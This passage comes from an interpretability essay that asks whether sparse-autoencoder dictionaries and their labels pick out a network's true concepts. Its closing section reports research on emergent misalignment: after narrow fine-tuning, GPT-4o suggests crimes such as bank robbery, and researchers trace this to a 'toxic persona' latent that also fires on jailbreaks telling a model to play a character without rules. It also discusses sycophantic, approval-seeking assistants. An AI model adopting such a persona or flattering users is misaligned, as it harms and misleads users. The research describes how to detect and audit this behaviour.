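| Random encoder patterns | 48% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Labels predicted firing with 90 percent accuracy for the fully trained SAE and 88 percent for the SAE with near-random directions, where guessing would give 50. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual scores aren't enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful units. They present this as a criticism of the scores, not of SAEs in general. Across layers and models, the fully trained SAEs still explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and had significantly better concept scores in 21 and editing scores in 20.

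The 88 percent figure is weaker evidence against labels than it looks, because a label describes when a latent fires, which depends on the encoder, and the encoder could still learn. Random encoder patterns are a fairer test of labels, and only about 30 percent of those latents had label scores above 0.7. The near-random directions could also change somewhat, since a similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn by 37 degrees, enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to its starting direction.

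The result is more troubling for anyone who uses labels to choose between dictionaries. Suppose two such SAEs start from different random directions, and each has a latent that learns to fire on French text and turns as far as it can towards the network's own direction for French, reaching a similarity of 0.6 with it. If the two starting directions and the French direction are all perpendicular, the two latents have a similarity of only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, about half the usual threshold for a match. Both could earn the label "French text" with a high score, so the labels would not help an analyst decide which of two quite different directions to use to remove the French from an activation.

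### Where labels stop holding

A label such as "political leaders" implies that the latent fires on political leaders in general, not only in passages like those the labelling model saw. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested this with Serbian, which people write in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. A fixed rule converts one script into the other, so a sentence can appear in both with the same wording and meaning.

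Karne used 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, with SAEs trained on Gemma 3 27B and labels from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents. The sentences shared many latents across languages. The active latents of an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase had an average overlap of 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. Karne then picked latents that fired on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase and had labels about content, and counted how often they failed to fire on other versions of the same sentence.

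| Version of the sentence | Misses at layer 16 | Misses at layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian original | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin script | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic script | 21.3% | 34.6% |

One latent labelled "Olympic athletes" fired on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in three of the four forms, but not in Serbian Cyrillic. Karne suggests that latents work best on the languages and scripts most common in the training text.

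The gap between Serbian and the other languages arises partly because Karne chose latents that fired on English and Russian. That choice doesn't affect the comparison between the two Serbian scripts. Karne also checked only the last token of each sentence, so a latent that seemed to miss a sentence may have fired on an earlier token, and a more general latent may have fired in its place. But a latent that tracked only the concept would not miss more often when the same words are written in a different script.

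Even within English, labels can also make latents seem more reliable than they are. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new passages similar to those on which a latent fires, without showing it the latent's label. In an SAE with about a million latents, they examined 1,347 whose labels scored at least 0.9. Most fired reliably on the new passages, but 82 fired on half of them or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. The quality of the new passages doesn't seem to explain this, since people judged 79 percent of those that failed to activate a latent indistinguishable from real examples, compared with 83 percent of those that did activate it. On average, latents in larger dictionaries were less reliable.

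An average label score also treats every latent as equally important. Zhang and Wang sampled more than 28,000 latents from over 600 SAEs and ranked them by dominance, a latent's average share of the total strength in the code. They gave a judge each latent's label and asked it to rank three passages by how strongly the latent fires on them. Guessing would give the right order one time in six. The judge was right 61.8 percent of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1 percent for the rest.

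The difference is small, and it was not significant in two of the seven kinds of SAE. But it appeared in about 65 percent of the SAEs, and it means that labels are slightly less accurate for the latents that contribute most to the code. Zhang and Wang call this hidden polysemanticity, because averaging over all latents hides it.

They also found latents with different labels but similar directions. In an SAE for Pythia 160M, one latent fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". The two rarely fire together, but their directions have a similarity of 0.74, and adding either one to an activation tended to make the same next word more likely. An analyst who counted labels would report two concepts, although the latents have much the same effect on the network.

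### Readability and habits of speech

Quine thought linguists carry the habits of their own language into the one they are translating, which is one reason they settle on "rabbit" for *gavagai*. He accepted this as a practical policy, but a translation manual's convenience for English speakers is not evidence about what the natives mean.

A preference for readable latents sometimes comes from the reader's language. The two compass dictionaries, one with "north" and "east" and the other with "north-east" and "south-east", rebuild every activation equally well. Their labels would also predict firing equally well, because each latent fires when the character faces within 90 degrees of its direction. If the first dictionary seems more natural, it is because English forms the word "north-east" from "north" and "east".

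In other cases, readability is better evidence than the linguist's convenience. Many ways of dividing up activations would produce units whose firing no short description could predict, so if a short English phrase predicts when a latent fires in new passages, an analyst has learned something about the latent. There is also reason to expect some of a language model's concepts to resemble ours. The model learned to predict text that people wrote, and the distinctions people have words for often help predict what they will write next.

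That reason doesn't cover distinctions that help with prediction but nobody has needed to name. A researcher who preferred the most readable dictionary might have counted Bricken and colleagues' puzzling third base64 latent as a defect. Readability is a fair reason to reject a dictionary whose latents nobody can describe, but a poor reason to choose between two dictionaries that both make sense.

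### What agreement between runs can establish

If separate runs of a training method produce different dictionaries, either the network has no single correct dictionary or the method doesn't reliably find it. Repeatability is therefore a precondition for trusting a method. One of the mismatched SAEs that Paulo and Belrose trained could still be correct by luck, but nobody would have grounds for picking it over the others.

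Runs can agree for reasons that have nothing to do with the network, so the inference doesn't work in reverse. A laboratory could get perfect agreement by using the same seed every time. Ten linguists from the same department might all translate *gavagai* as "rabbit" because they learned the rule that short words name whole objects, and their agreement would not be evidence for that rule.

The sparsity penalty can serve as that rule. Suppose a network has a direction for mathematics and a perpendicular direction for algebra, both of length 1. Every mathematical text activates "mathematics" at strength 1, and the quarter that concern algebra also activate "algebra" at strength 1. Later layers use the "mathematics" direction for all these texts, so the correct dictionary has these two directions. An SAE with two latents could learn them, or it could learn "mathematics" and a direction halfway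 between the two.

| Dictionary | Code for a geometry text | Code for an algebra text | Average total strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's own directions | mathematics 1 | mathematics 1, algebra 1 | 1.25 |
| "Mathematics" and the halfway direction | mathematics 1 | halfway 1.41 | 1.10 |

Both dictionaries rebuild every activation exactly, but the wrong one has a lower L1 penalty than any other pair of directions. When directions have length 1, the total strength of a code can't be less than the length of the activation it rebuilds, and only a latent that points straight at the activation reaches this minimum. Every run that trains successfully will therefore find the same two latents, whatever its seed. A TopK SAE with one active latent would also learn them, so switching to another common method might not reveal the error.

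The wrong dictionary would also be easy to read. Its first latent fires on geometry and arithmetic but never on algebra, a case of feature absorption. A labelling model given only passages on which this latent fires would probably label it "mathematics". If a test used 50 such passages and 50 random ones, and one of the random passages was about algebra, the label would still score 99 percent. Every run would produce this readable latent, even though it doesn't fire on a quarter of the texts where the network uses the concept.

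Agreement between runs is stronger evidence when the runs differ in ways that could have exposed a mistake. Changing the objective can expose this mistake, while changing only the seed can't. A Matryoshka SAE whose smallest dictionary had room for only one latent would reconstruct the activations better if that latent fired on all mathematical texts, including algebra. The two methods would then disagree, which would show that the choice of method had affected the answer, though it wouldn't show which method was right.

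Even when runs agree on correct latents, their agreement is weak evidence of what they have all missed. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial data from 3,200 directions, some much more common than others, and trained four kinds of SAE with 3,200 latents each. All four explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the directions, and TopK recovered 43 percent. Almost all the directions they found were among the most common. Runs that share this bias toward common directions could agree on every latent they recover and still all miss the same rare directions.

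Bricken and colleagues compared SAEs trained on two one-layer language models with different seeds. The typical latent had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest counterpart in the other model, compared with 0.46 for neurons. They took this as evidence that the latents were not just artefacts of dictionary learning, or that if they were, the method produced them "in some consistent way". The comparison could not rule out a consistent artefact, because the two models had the same design and training data and the SAEs used the same method.

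Their comparison with earlier work is better evidence on that point. Several of their latents, including those for base64, hexadecimal numbers and text in capitals, resembled neurons they had already found in networks designed to have more readable ones. They had found those neurons without an SAE, so the sparsity penalty can't explain the resemblance. It might still reflect the text the networks learned from, and people are more likely to notice a match when they can read both units.

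## The network's own computation as a ground for preferring a dictionary

SAEs trained on a network that represents mathematics and algebra separately can reliably learn a readable direction halfway between the two. That direction is wrong because the network's later layers don't use it. What later layers respond to is the best candidate for a fact that decides between dictionaries, because it doesn't depend on an analyst's taste or purpose.

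### Fifty variables or a thousand animals

In a comment on *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (ryan_greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), an online dialogue, the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq described a network that draws animals. When a user types "draw me a giraffe", the network's first thirty layers determine what to draw and summarise it in fifty numbers, for properties such as furriness, size and length of tail. The next thirty layers turn those numbers into shapes and don't deal with giraffes as such.

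Bushnaq guessed that an SAE trained on the second half would nevertheless find "giraffe" and "elephant", and that a larger one would find "fat giraffe". A latent for each animal lets the SAE describe a drawing with one active latent instead of fifty. An analyst might then conclude that the network had squeezed a thousand animals into a small space. But if someone set the fifty variables to describe a unicorn, the network would draw a unicorn, even if it had never seen one in training. An analyst could predict this by knowing the fifty variables, but not from a list of animals alone.

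Bushnaq objects more broadly that sparsity favours the wrong kind of variable. Good variables for a calculation are often few in number, vary independently and are all in use at once, like the temperature and volume of a gas, whereas sparse latents are numerous and mostly inactive on any given input.

A commenter called nostalgebraist replied that a language model differs from the drawing network because it can do a huge number of tasks but does only a few at a time. A complete list of its variables might include the height of an animal, the mood of a Latin verb and the position in a computer program. The list would have far more entries than an activation has dimensions, and most of them would be irrelevant to any given passage. The network can therefore reuse the same space for different tasks, and a sparse description suits it even if each task uses many variables at once.

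An SAE also has a limited number of latents. A dictionary of 65,536 could give fifty latents each to about 1,300 tasks, but a thousand each to only 65. Nostalgebraist thought this limit might lead an SAE to learn the fifty variables, but granted that an SAE with a large dictionary and only one task to cover would fail as Bushnaq described.

The reply is convincing about sparsity between tasks, but less so about what an SAE finds within each task. A TopK SAE with 32 active latents can't use fifty at once, however little room it has for animal latents. Larger dictionaries also tend to add compound latents, as in the experiments on dictionary size. Sam Marks, another commenter, gave a different reason for hope. A network trained to predict text learns many of the text's patterns, so a cluster in its activations probably reflects something it has learned. This makes it more likely that the network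 has learned about giraffes, but the layers that draw giraffes might still use only the fifty numbers.

### Structure that later layers ignore

Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* generalises the worry by distinguishing "features of the activations" from "features of the model". Activations can contain patterns that the network never uses. Suppose a network treats its two input numbers as unrelated, although every pair in its data lies on a complicated curve. An analyst who studied the activations would find the curve and might think it important.

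Calculation also leaves by-products. In one of Apollo's examples, a layer of ten neurons computes the square of a number, but three neurons are enough to show the problem. Suppose their activations are *x*, *x* − 1 and *x* − 2, with negative values set to zero, and the next layer adds the first activation to twice each of the others.

| *x* | Activations | Result in the next layer |
|---|---|---|
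| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| 2 | (2, 1, 0) | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| 3 | (3, 2, 1) | 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 |

The next layer responds only to the direction (1, 2, 2). The activations (3, 2, 1) and (5, 1, 1) have the same effect on it, because both have a dot product of 9 with that direction. An SAE trained on these activations could have separate latents for "*x* is 2" and "*x* is 3". These would be easy to read and might appear in every run, but neither would point along (1, 2, 2). Nothing in the activations alone singles out that direction.

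Here an analyst can find the direction by looking at the next layer's weights. This is much harder in Apollo's larger example, where 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 functions and each function needs ten neurons, so the functions share neurons. In a discussion of the post, an author agreed that the argument was not conclusive. Later layers may use most of the structure that SAEs find, but an analyst has to check whether they do.

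### Ablation, steering and swaps

Analysts usually check by changing an activation and seeing what happens to the output. In ablation, they set a latent's strength to zero or subtract a direction. In steering, they add a direction, as in the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration. In a swap, often called activation patching, they copy part of an activation from one input to another. For instance, they could replace the "red" part of the activation for a red circle with the "blue" part from a blue square. If the network handles colour separately from shape, it should then describe a blue circle.

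These tests can distinguish between dictionaries when reconstruction can't. In the network with perpendicular directions for mathematics and algebra, the activation for an algebra text is (1, 1), where the first number is the strength of "mathematics" and the second is the strength of "algebra". The SAE's dictionary has "mathematics" and the direction halfway between the two instead of "algebra", so its code for this text uses only the halfway latent.

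| Edit to the activation | Result | Mathematics left | Algebra left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Switch off the SAE's "mathematics" latent | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Switch off the SAE's halfway latent | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Subtract the network's "mathematics" component | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Subtract the network's "algebra" component | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |

If later layers read the two directions separately, the last two edits have different effects. After the first, the network might no longer assign high probability to words like "theorem" but still assign it to "factorise". If later layers instead read only the halfway direction, each edit would reduce the reading from 1.41 to 0.71, and the two would affect the output in the same way. The experiment can therefore show that the SAE's dictionary is wrong.

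An analyst who edited only the SAE's own latents could miss this. The SAE's "mathematics" latent is already inactive on algebra texts, so switching it off does nothing, and the analyst might conclude that the network doesn't use general mathematics there. A fair comparison has to include edits based on each dictionary.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Causal tests would settle more if only one explanation could pass them. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked whether only one can, using networks small enough for them to list the candidate explanations. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to calculate this, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

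The researchers first looked for circuits, which are parts of a network that still give the right answers when everything else is removed, and found 85 perfect ones. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", consistent with its activations and with the neurons feeding into it. Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543.

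Some of this freedom comes from having to decide when a neuron counts as "on". Suppose a neuron adds two binary inputs, A and B, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. An analyst who sets the threshold at 0.5 will say it computes "A or B", and one who sets it at 1.5 will say "A and B". The rest of the circuit rules out some of these choices, but usually leaves many.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that carry out its steps. They tested each match by copying the neurons' activations from one input to another. If certain neurons hold the answer to "A or B", for example, this swap should change the network's output exactly as changing that step changes the algorithm's answer. They tried two algorithms on the same network, and both passed perfectly, with 159 different matches between steps and neurons.

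Increasing the width of the two hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches that passed the swap test from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 percent had exactly one match. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't single one out.

These totals make the conflict look worse than it is. Two explanations count as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, but a network might contain two working copies, and then both explanations would be true. The 45,543 interpretations also didn't have to pass the swap test. Two different algorithms did pass it, which is more serious, but the test doesn't require an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states. Méloux and colleagues suggest that a stricter test should.

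One objection is that toy networks leave far more room for competing explanations than language models do. An explanation of a network that computes "exclusive or" has to be right for only four combinations of inputs, apart from small amounts of noise. An explanation of a language model would have to fit countless passages, and its account of any part that serves many tasks would have to fit all of them.

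The experiments partly support this objection. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, then did not change significantly. But language models are also much larger, and larger networks had more explanations. In a bigger network trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, the final part alone contained 3,209 working circuits. That part was only three neurons wide, so the result is weak evidence about large models. Nobody has shown whether the variety of tasks or the number of neurons matters more at the scale of a language model.

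One response is to set a lower standard for explanations. Méloux and colleagues recount a dispute in which Makelov and others warned that a swap can activate "dormant pathways", which play no part in the network's normal work, and so can give a false picture of how it operates. Wu and others replied that an explanation found this way still lets people predict and control the network. That may be enough for someone who only wants to change an output, but it doesn't mean the explanation describes what the network does when nobody interferes.

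### Decomposing the weights

Another response is to make the test harder, as parameter decomposition does by dividing up the network's weights instead of its activations. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), its proponents reason that training encodes a network's mechanisms in its weights, so the weights are a natural place to look for them.

The first such method, from *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), splits a network into components that add up to the original weights, with only a few needed for any input. Each component takes as much memory as the whole network, which limits the method to small cases. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced a cheaper version. Bushnaq, who had proposed the animal-drawing example, then helped to extend this work to a language model with 67 million parameters. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in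 *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

where each term is a subcomponent that reads from one direction, $v_c$, and writes to another, $u_c$. A second network estimates which subcomponents matter for each token, and training keeps that number small. Training also turns down the rest by varying amounts, including combinations chosen to do as much damage as possible, and requires the output to stay nearly the same. A part that supposedly doesn't matter must therefore be safe to leave in, take out or partly remove.

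This removes the incentive for feature splitting. Suppose a matrix passes on a character's compass direction unchanged, and someone splits it into eight narrow subcomponents, one for each main compass point. When the character faces east, the "east" subcomponent alone gives the correct result, (1, 0). Leaving "north-east" on as well adds (0.5, 0.5), and the result is (1.5, 0.5), which is too long and points 18 degrees off course. The split therefore fails the test that unneeded subcomponents can be left on without changing the result. An ordinary SAE never has to pass this test, because its inactive latents are always zero.

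Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of subcomponents available to parameter decomposition eightfold, and it always used between 6,500 and 7,000 of them. For comparison, they trained transcoders, which are related to SAEs and approximate a layer's computation. The number of latents the transcoders used grew almost in proportion to the number available. This suggests that the analyst's choice of size affects parameter decomposition much less than it affects transcoders.

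A steady count doesn't show that the method is equally independent of the random seed. Two runs could each use 7,000 subcomponents and still divide the weights differently. In the compass matrix, for example, subcomponents for east and north add up to exactly the same matrix as subcomponents for north-east and north-west. If characters face every way equally often and later layers treat all directions alike, neither pair has an advantage. Grouping the subcomponents could remove the difference by treating the whole plane as one unit. Bushnaq and colleagues developed a way to group them but seldom used it in their analysis.

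Their results also include a case where causal evidence favours one decomposition over another. Attention layers move information between tokens. Each layer is divided by design into "heads", which researchers have usually studied one at a time. In the second of the model's four layers, several heads attend to recent tokens. Removing one subcomponent greatly reduced this attention, while removing others had little effect. That subcomponent is spread over several heads, so the head seems the wrong unit for describing this behaviour.

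The decomposition is still far from complete. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the subcomponents with any estimated importance, the prediction loss rose from the original model's 2.71 to 2.94, about what that model had reached after 12 percent of its training. The output also changed drastically when they searched long enough for a damaging combination of supposedly unimportant parts, although they don't think a good decomposition has to survive every such attack. They also acknowledge that calling the components a network's true mechanisms assumes that networks larger than toy models have such mechanisms.

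### From use to meaning

Even a perfect decomposition of the weights would not include labels for its components. A reader of the Apollo post objected that even someone who fully understands the weights of a classifier that separates A from B can't judge its safety without knowing what A and B are. Causal tests identify the vehicles of representation but not what they represent.

Researchers use "feature" both for a part of a network and for a property of its input, so they can easily confuse the two. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* gives examples of both uses, such as a curve detector inside a network and a dog's snout in a picture. A test showing that a detector is causally important doesn't show whether it detects dogs or merely fluffy things.

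The simplest theory of content is that an internal state represents whatever causes it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) explains why the philosopher Jerry Fodor rejected this theory. Suppose seeing a dog produces a state in someone's brain, and seeing a horse in poor light produces the same state. On this theory, the state represents "dog, or horse in poor light", so the person didn't mistake the horse for a dog. Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Labels for latents have the same problem, because they usually come from a list of the passages on which a latent fires.

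Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske tied content to function instead. On this kind of theory, a state represents dogs if its function is to help the animal respond to dogs, so the horse counts as an error. Donald Davidson's "Swampman" is a problem for the traditional version, in which states get their functions from evolution. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance creates a copy of a person, with the same internal organisation but no history. Nicholas Shea replies that Swampman's states would have no settled content at first but would acquire it through learning and feedback. Landau and Keren think this helps with language models, which were trained but did not evolve. They also stress that content depends on how the rest of the system uses a state.

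A functional theory explains what is wrong with the label for the "Stark" latent, which seemed to be about authority even though the network's weights were random. The network had not been trained, so nothing in it had a function, and the latent had no content for a label to describe.

Under this theory, causal tests also help us choose labels. Suppose a latent fires on messages from users who are both pleased and polite. If later layers use it to determine whether the model continues with the same approach, "the user is pleased" is the better label, and firing on a courteous complaint is an error. If they use it to match the reply's tone to the user's, "the user is polite" is better.

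Williams and colleagues describe a similar standard for beliefs, proposed by the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann. A state that carries information counts as a belief only if the system uses it to produce behaviour that suits what the state represents.

How the network uses a latent can still leave the choice of label open. If every polite user in training was also pleased, and later layers use the latent in a way that suits both, then the labels "polite" and "pleased" explain equally well why the latent was useful. Testing it on a blunt compliment, where the user is pleased but not polite, helps to predict the network's behaviour but doesn't show which of the two the latent was for. Even complete evidence about the network could therefore leave the latent's content indeterminate.

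### Computation without a matching latent

When we look for the directions that later layers use, we assume that the network represents concepts as directions. Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind who uses SAEs himself, questions this assumption in *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). The strong feature hypothesis combines the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis with the assumption that every direction has a simple meaning. If it were true, a long enough list of latents would describe the network completely.

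Some directions might have a clear function in the network's calculation but no meaning outside it. For example, a network could keep count of how many times it has repeated a step, as some programs do. The passages on which a latent for that count fired might have nothing obvious in common. A latent's function can also vary. In small Pythia models, Smith found latents that helped track whether a noun was singular or plural in a certain kind of sentence, although the examples on which they fired most strongly suggested something narrower. A label based on those examples could be accurate and still leave out what the latent did in that kind of sentence.

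His deeper objection is that a system can know something without representing it anywhere, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called tacit representation. A chess player's brain might contain the rule for moving a knight, or it might contain a collection of habits that together produce legal moves. The chess program AlphaZero may have a real preference for one move over another because it has searched many possible continuations, even if the reason isn't stored anywhere in the program. A bacterium likewise behaves as if it were trying to reproduce, though it has no internal symbol for reproduction.

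If a network's grasp of some concept is tacit, every dictionary will lack a latent for it, and causal tests won't favour one dictionary over another on that point. Smith accepts that networks represent many interesting things as directions and that an SAE can help to find them, but he doubts that a catalogue of latents could ever guarantee that nothing is missing. Even a correct entry may explain little. For example, saying that a network recognises Arabic "with an Arabic feature" leaves open whether it detects the letters or the grammar.

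### One activation, several users

Later layers also need not all use the same directions. Suppose the animal-drawing network can also answer questions. The part that draws reads furriness, size and length of tail. Another part stores the fact that elephants live in Africa, and responds to a single direction that combines all fifty variables in the proportions typical of an elephant.

The drawing part looks simple with a dictionary of fifty variables, but the fact about elephants depends on all fifty latents. A dictionary of a thousand animals reduces that fact to one latent, but the drawing part then has to collect information about size from every animal. If one dictionary contained both sets of latents at full strength, its reconstruction would be double the original activation. Halving all the strengths would make the reconstructions accurate, but the codes would no longer match the values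 that either part of the network reads.

Each dictionary is correct about part of the network, and causal tests could show which part. So the network's own computation may pick out several correct dictionaries for a layer, one for each calculation that uses the layer, instead of the single one it was supposed to pick out. This pluralism depends on how the network is built, whereas Williams and colleagues' version depends on what the analyst wants to explain.

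The premise that no further fact decides between dictionaries is therefore too strong. The way later layers use activations can give us reason to prefer separate directions for mathematics and algebra to a direction halfway between them, and, in the part of the network that draws, a dictionary of fifty variables to one of a thousand animals. It can't settle the choice between two working copies of the same calculation, or between two sets of axes that later layers use in the same way. Those ties do little harm, since analysts who choose differently will still expect the same outputs. A tie between labels can matter more, because two labels that explain a latent's usefulness in training equally well can lead analysts to expect different behaviour in situations that training never included.

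## What the disagreement means for finding a model's goals

Safety researchers want to know a model's goals mainly because goals help predict what it will do in situations its training didn't include. They have used SAEs in several audits of models that misbehave, and Anthropic now reports SAE results in safety documents for its new models. How much the disagreement among dictionaries matters to these audits depends on what the auditors claim to have found.

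### Three claims

An auditor who reports finding "approval" in a model could mean any of these:

1. The dictionary contains a latent labelled "approval".
2. The model represents approval.
3. The model aims at approval.

The argument about rival dictionaries does not undermine the claim about the dictionary, because that claim concerns one SAE and its labels. It stays true even if no other SAE has such a latent.

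The claim that the model represents approval has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, the activations carry information about approval and later layers use it. An auditor can check that with probes and interventions, whichever dictionary the idea came from. On the strong reading, approval is one of the units the model computes with, not just something an analyst can put together from "the user" and "pleased". Dictionaries disagree about units, so to support the strong reading the auditor also needs evidence that later layers use one division rather than another.

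The claim about a model's aims is separate from the claim about what it represents. A model can represent approval without seeking it, and it could perhaps seek approval tacitly, with nothing inside it that represents approval. Disagreement among dictionaries mostly affects how the claim about aims is worded, because auditors with different lists of concepts will describe the goal differently. A unique dictionary would give them all the same words, but they would still have to find out whether the model was aiming at anything on the list.

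### From concepts to goals

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (2025), separates finding a system's concepts from finding its propositional attitudes, which are stances, such as belief or desire, towards something that can be true or false. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". The stance matters as much as the content, since a system that believes a war has started is very different from one that wants a war.

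Chalmers proposes building a "thought logging" system that would list another system's attitudes as they arise. In his example, a chess program has the goal of winning, assigns a probability of 0.8 to the claim that moving its queen to f8 will win, and so adopts the goal of making that move. An SAE might at best list the active concepts, such as "winning", "queen" and "f8". The same list would fit a program that was worried about its opponent winning with that move.

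He considers SAEs a promising start because they can find concepts that nobody thought to look for, whereas a probe finds only what its designer trained it to find. But he thinks an SAE could not possibly have a latent for every proposition. With 1,000 people and 1,000 places, there are a million propositions of the form "this person lives in that place". A hundred such relations would give 100 million propositions, about three times the 34 million latents in the largest SAE trained on Claude 3 Sonnet.

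A network must combine concepts into propositions, and an auditor has to work out how. Chalmers describes a method by Feng and others that works this out for simple cases. One probe finds names, another finds countries, and a third detects which name belongs with which country, so the researchers can read off the proposition that Greg lives in Italy. Chalmers thought it unclear from published work whether SAEs pick up attitudes such as goals.

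A latent with a goal-like label may not even stand for a concept. Claude 3 Sonnet's "sycophancy" latent fires when the model is being sycophantic, but as Chalmers points out, someone can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy. The latent might correspond to a trait of the model, a concept, or an aim of being sycophantic. We can't tell which from a list of the passages on which it fires.

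Chalmers discusses the principle that a system desires something roughly when it acts in ways that would bring it about if its beliefs were true. An auditor can therefore get better evidence of a model's goals by changing its beliefs and observing how it acts. Suppose the auditor tells a flattering assistant that the next user hates flattery. An assistant that wants approval should stop flattering, while one that flatters out of habit should continue. A latent for approval might fire in both cases, so an auditor who only read the list of active latents would miss the difference, however good the dictionary.

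Even this kind of evidence may leave some questions about goals without an answer. Quine's radical translation led to Davidson's radical interpretation, in which an interpreter infers someone's beliefs, desires and meanings together from behaviour. In 1974 the philosopher David Lewis widened the evidence to every physical fact about the person. Nobody can collect all those facts about a person, but an auditor can come close with a neural network, which makes Chalmers fairly hopeful. But he grants that theories based on how a system uses its internal states "often leave many indeterminacies". Someone could consistently believe in a single correct dictionary and still doubt that there is always a fact about what a model wants.

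### The villain in GPT-4o

The best-known use of an SAE to explain a model's bad behaviour is in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). The paper is about how fine-tuning a model (training it further on a small, specialised dataset) on bad answers in one narrow area can make it behave badly in general. After training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, for example, OpenAI's GPT-4o responded to a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

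Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of GPT-4o before it was trained as an assistant. They gave 44 test prompts to the assistant before and after fine-tuning, and selected 1,000 latents whose average strength had risen. They then added each latent's direction to the original assistant's activations and looked for an increase in malicious answers. The study focused on the ten latents with the strongest effects.

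The strongest latent, which they labelled "toxic persona", fires on quotations from morally dubious characters. It also fires on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training), especially those that tell the model to play a character without rules. Adding the latent's direction made the original GPT-4o answer like a comic villain, and subtracting it suppressed the fine-tuned models' bad behaviour. The increase in the latent's strength perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others in the experiment.

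The latent also gave an earlier warning than the behavioural test. It activated more strongly when only 5 percent of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the test detected misalignment only once 25 percent of the health advice, or 75 percent of the code, was bad.

Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it. In support of this, they found that adding the "toxic persona" direction to the original model made it better at predicting every dataset of bad advice and worse at predicting nearly all the good advice.

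The SAE was helpful here but not essential. Wang and colleagues report that it immediately gave them hypotheses to test and led to faster progress than simpler methods. But they also describe work by Soligo and others, who compared average activations on aligned and misaligned answers and found a direction that worked in much the same way. Adding it made an aligned model misaligned, and removing it made misaligned models better behaved. The SAE added a latent that Wang and colleagues could look up in other texts, which is how they arrived at the idea of a persona.

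This is strong evidence that GPT-4o represents something like a villain and that the representation affects its answers. It is weaker evidence about a goal, because a character can have many aims, or just a nasty manner. Strengthening the "toxic persona" latent led to more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors, while strengthening a latent for sarcasm and satire did increase factual errors. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched that of any single latent.

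Six of the ten latents are at least loosely related to sarcasm, and their directions tend to be more alike than those of random latents. This looks like feature splitting, so the number of "misaligned personas" probably depends as much on the SAE as on GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues did not repeat the analysis with a second SAE.

*Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025) partly repeats the study on two smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, after fine-tuning them on bad medical advice. The SAEs had 131,072 latents, including some for evil characters, psychological manipulation, sarcasm and doing the opposite of what is expected. Removing ten selected latents from each model considerably reduced its misaligned answers but didn't eliminate them. Puzzlingly, many of the same latents also grew stronger after fine-tuning on *good* medical advice, though usually by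 less.

This suggests that the general finding doesn't depend on one unusual SAE, but because the models differ, it doesn't show that a second dictionary for GPT-4o would contain the same latents. Another experiment compared four SAEs trained on the same layer of Llama with different mixtures of text. The SAE trained only on ordinary pre-training text yielded substantially fewer latents related to misalignment than those trained partly or wholly on conversations. The researchers called this result preliminary. They counted these latents in each SAE but didn't check whether they were the same across SAEs.

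When the fine-tuning was repeated with three seeds, 145 of the 200 latents that changed most in Llama were the same each time. This suggests the list doesn't depend heavily on the fine-tuning seed, but every run used the same SAE, so the result doesn't show how the list would change with a different one.

### Latents that could matter and latents that did

Adding a direction to an activation shows what a latent *can* do to a model, but the model may behave badly for some other reason. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, therefore tried to estimate how much each latent contributed to a particular answer. They score a latent with direction *d* as

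$$\delta = -(g \cdot d)\,\big((a - \bar{a}) \cdot d\big)$$

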